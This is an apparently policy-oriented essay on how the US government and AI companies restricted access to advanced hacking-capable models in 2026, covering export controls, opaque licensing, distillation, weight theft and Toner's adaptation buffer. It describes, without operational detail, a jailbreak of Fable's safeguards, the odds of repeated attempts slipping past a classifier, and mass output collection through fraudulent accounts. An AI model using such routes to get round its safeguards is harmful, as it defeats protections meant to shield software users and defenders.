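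If that account is accurate, the demonstration showed almost no marginal risk, to use Kapoor and colleagues' measure. The government never published its own account, and officials may have known of something worse. Anthropic also had an interest in describing the problem as small. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also said it suspected that no model could yet resist every jailbreak.

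The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, a user would need about 69 attempts for an even chance of success. A program could make that many attempts, but Anthropic could notice the many blocked requests.

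OpenAI avoided a similar letter by agreeing to delay a broad launch. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that this was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, the company did not think the process should become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

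### Is this licensing?

Under Section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in the section may be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Tech Policy Press notes that the May draft had a similar clause, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

Think tanks on both the right and the left nevertheless call the result licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order set up an involuntary regime in practice, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created one. On this view, OpenAI had seen what happened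 to Anthropic and understood that a government request was not really optional.

They are right about June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence. The denial in the order doesn't contradict this, because it limits only the powers that one section of the order creates, and the department was using existing export law. It is harder to judge whether the description still fits. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen (2026) explains the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

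A normal licensing system has published standards, and an applicant who fails can usually appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this one "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Its main worry is favouritism. In one of its hypothetical examples, the government names one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. The Center offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out if the rules were secret.

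### How the abilities spread anyway

Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI work only while nobody else offers a model as good. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about 3 months behind the best models on average, at the short end of the Singapore Consensus's range of 3 to 12 months. Neither figure is specifically about hacking.

Abilities also spread quickly to a company's own cheaper products. Anthropic tests how many of 1,829 published software flaws its models can rediscover. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 89.6 per cent for the newest Mythos and 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off, higher than Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted model. Anthropic therefore has to guard Opus as well, and its programme for security teams now covers the advanced hacking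 abilities of Opus and the still cheaper Sonnet.

Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs, a method called distillation. A copier sends the strong model many questions, throws away the answers that fail a check, and trains a weaker model on the rest. The Stanford group that made a chatbot for less than $600 in 2023 did this with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. That year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that the method seemed to copy style better than ability. It works much better when the answers include the strong model's reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a mid-sized model on examples produced with R1, and the model then solved about 73 per cent of the problems from a difficult school mathematics competition. The same model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

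Developers try to detect copying by distillation, but it can look like ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Fable 5 sent questions about distillation, hacking and biology to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026).

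Releasing one model in two forms partly protects against copying. Outsiders can't collect large numbers of Mythos's answers about hacking, but they can collect Fable's answers about ordinary programming, which requires much of the same skill as hacking.

The two forms give less protection against theft. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a thief who stole Fable's weights would probably have most of what makes Mythos dangerous, without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that offer customers access to the model. Selling it that widely probably requires copies in more data centres than a small programme like Glasswing would need.

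The US government could shut down Fable in an evening because Anthropic ran it, but it can't do the same to a model whose weights have been published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left Washington little room to regulate open-weight models. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and RANE warned in June that holding back American models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Customers who switched would often be using a model that nobody monitors.

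### The adaptation buffer

In April 2025, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, had argued against trying to permanently stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. She reasoned that the cost of matching a given ability falls so fast that permanent control would require ever more intrusive policing. She wanted governments and companies to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide spread.

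Suppose a leading company builds the first model able to find a certain class of software flaws, and open models match it six months later. If defenders get the model at once and need four months to find the flaws, write fixes and install them, they finish two months before attackers can download an equivalent. If they need nine months, attackers have three months to exploit the flaws that remain. The table also covers cases where defenders get the model two months late and where open models catch up in three months.

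| Defenders get the model | Repairs take | Exposed if open models trail by 6 months | Exposed if they trail by 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 months | Not exposed | 1 month |
| At once | 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2 months late | 4 months | Not exposed, with no time to spare | 3 months |
| 2 months late | 9 months | 5 months | 8 months |

The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June had waited roughly two months. The initial partners included Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have large security teams and are probably among the fastest to make repairs. A small hospital is likely to be late to get access and slow to make repairs, which puts it in the bottom row. Trump's order addresses this by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive AI, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and to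 set up a clearinghouse for finding flaws and distributing fixes. These measures fit Toner's idea much better than the export controls did, because the controls took Mythos 5 away from the people using it for defence.

Restricted access makes the buffer usable. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, an attacker could have subscribed on the first day and started looking for a jailbreak. But slow defenders can't finish their repairs before the next buffer starts. Anthropic announced four Mythos models in the seven months from April to November, about one every ten weeks. An organisation that takes nine months to make repairs would still have been fixing the flaws the first model found when the fourth appeared.

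Repeated searches seem to help those who can keep up. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round with a newer Claude model had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox, though Mythos 5.2 still found about twice as many as Mythos 5.1 had. The buffer is harder to use against biological threats because some preparations, such as faster vaccines, take years.

### Who has to wait

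Restriction in 2026 delayed access to particular abilities, and the delay was longest for people with the least skill and money. Someone who could only type requests into a commercial service could not get Mythos's full help with hacking without a jailbreak or a leak. A professional gang had to wait for open models to catch up, and would then need a few rented chips to run them. A government with good hackers might not have to wait, because it might steal the weights or train its own model.

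Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. In late November, more than seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, Britain's NCSC found that the attackers it was watching were using AI to exploit only old weaknesses. If Mythos had been on general sale without safeguards, at least some of them would probably have used it to find new ones. But the old weaknesses still worked, so the attackers may not have needed new ones, and keeping Mythos from them did not stop the attacks they carried out with cheap open models or resold access.

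The restrictions behind this delay also burdened legitimate users. Biologists and security testers got weaker answers, and every Fable customer lost the service for 19 days over a flaw that may have been minor. Anthropic also keeps Fable and Mythos users' conversations for 30 days by default to check for misuse, which is awkward for anyone with confidential data. The verification programmes reduce some of these burdens, but an established company will probably find it easier to prove its good intentions than a student or an independent researcher will.

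Restricting access could affect the distribution of power for longer than any single delay lasts. Open models will probably give everyone the abilities of Mythos Preview before long, but by then the leading companies will have something stronger, and they and the government will again decide who gets it first. Companies with early access can protect themselves and build products with the new model while their competitors wait. In 2023 Bengio proposed a network of independent public laboratories to prevent this kind of concentration of power. In 2026 a few private companies made most of the decisions about access, and the administration made the rest without having published its rules.
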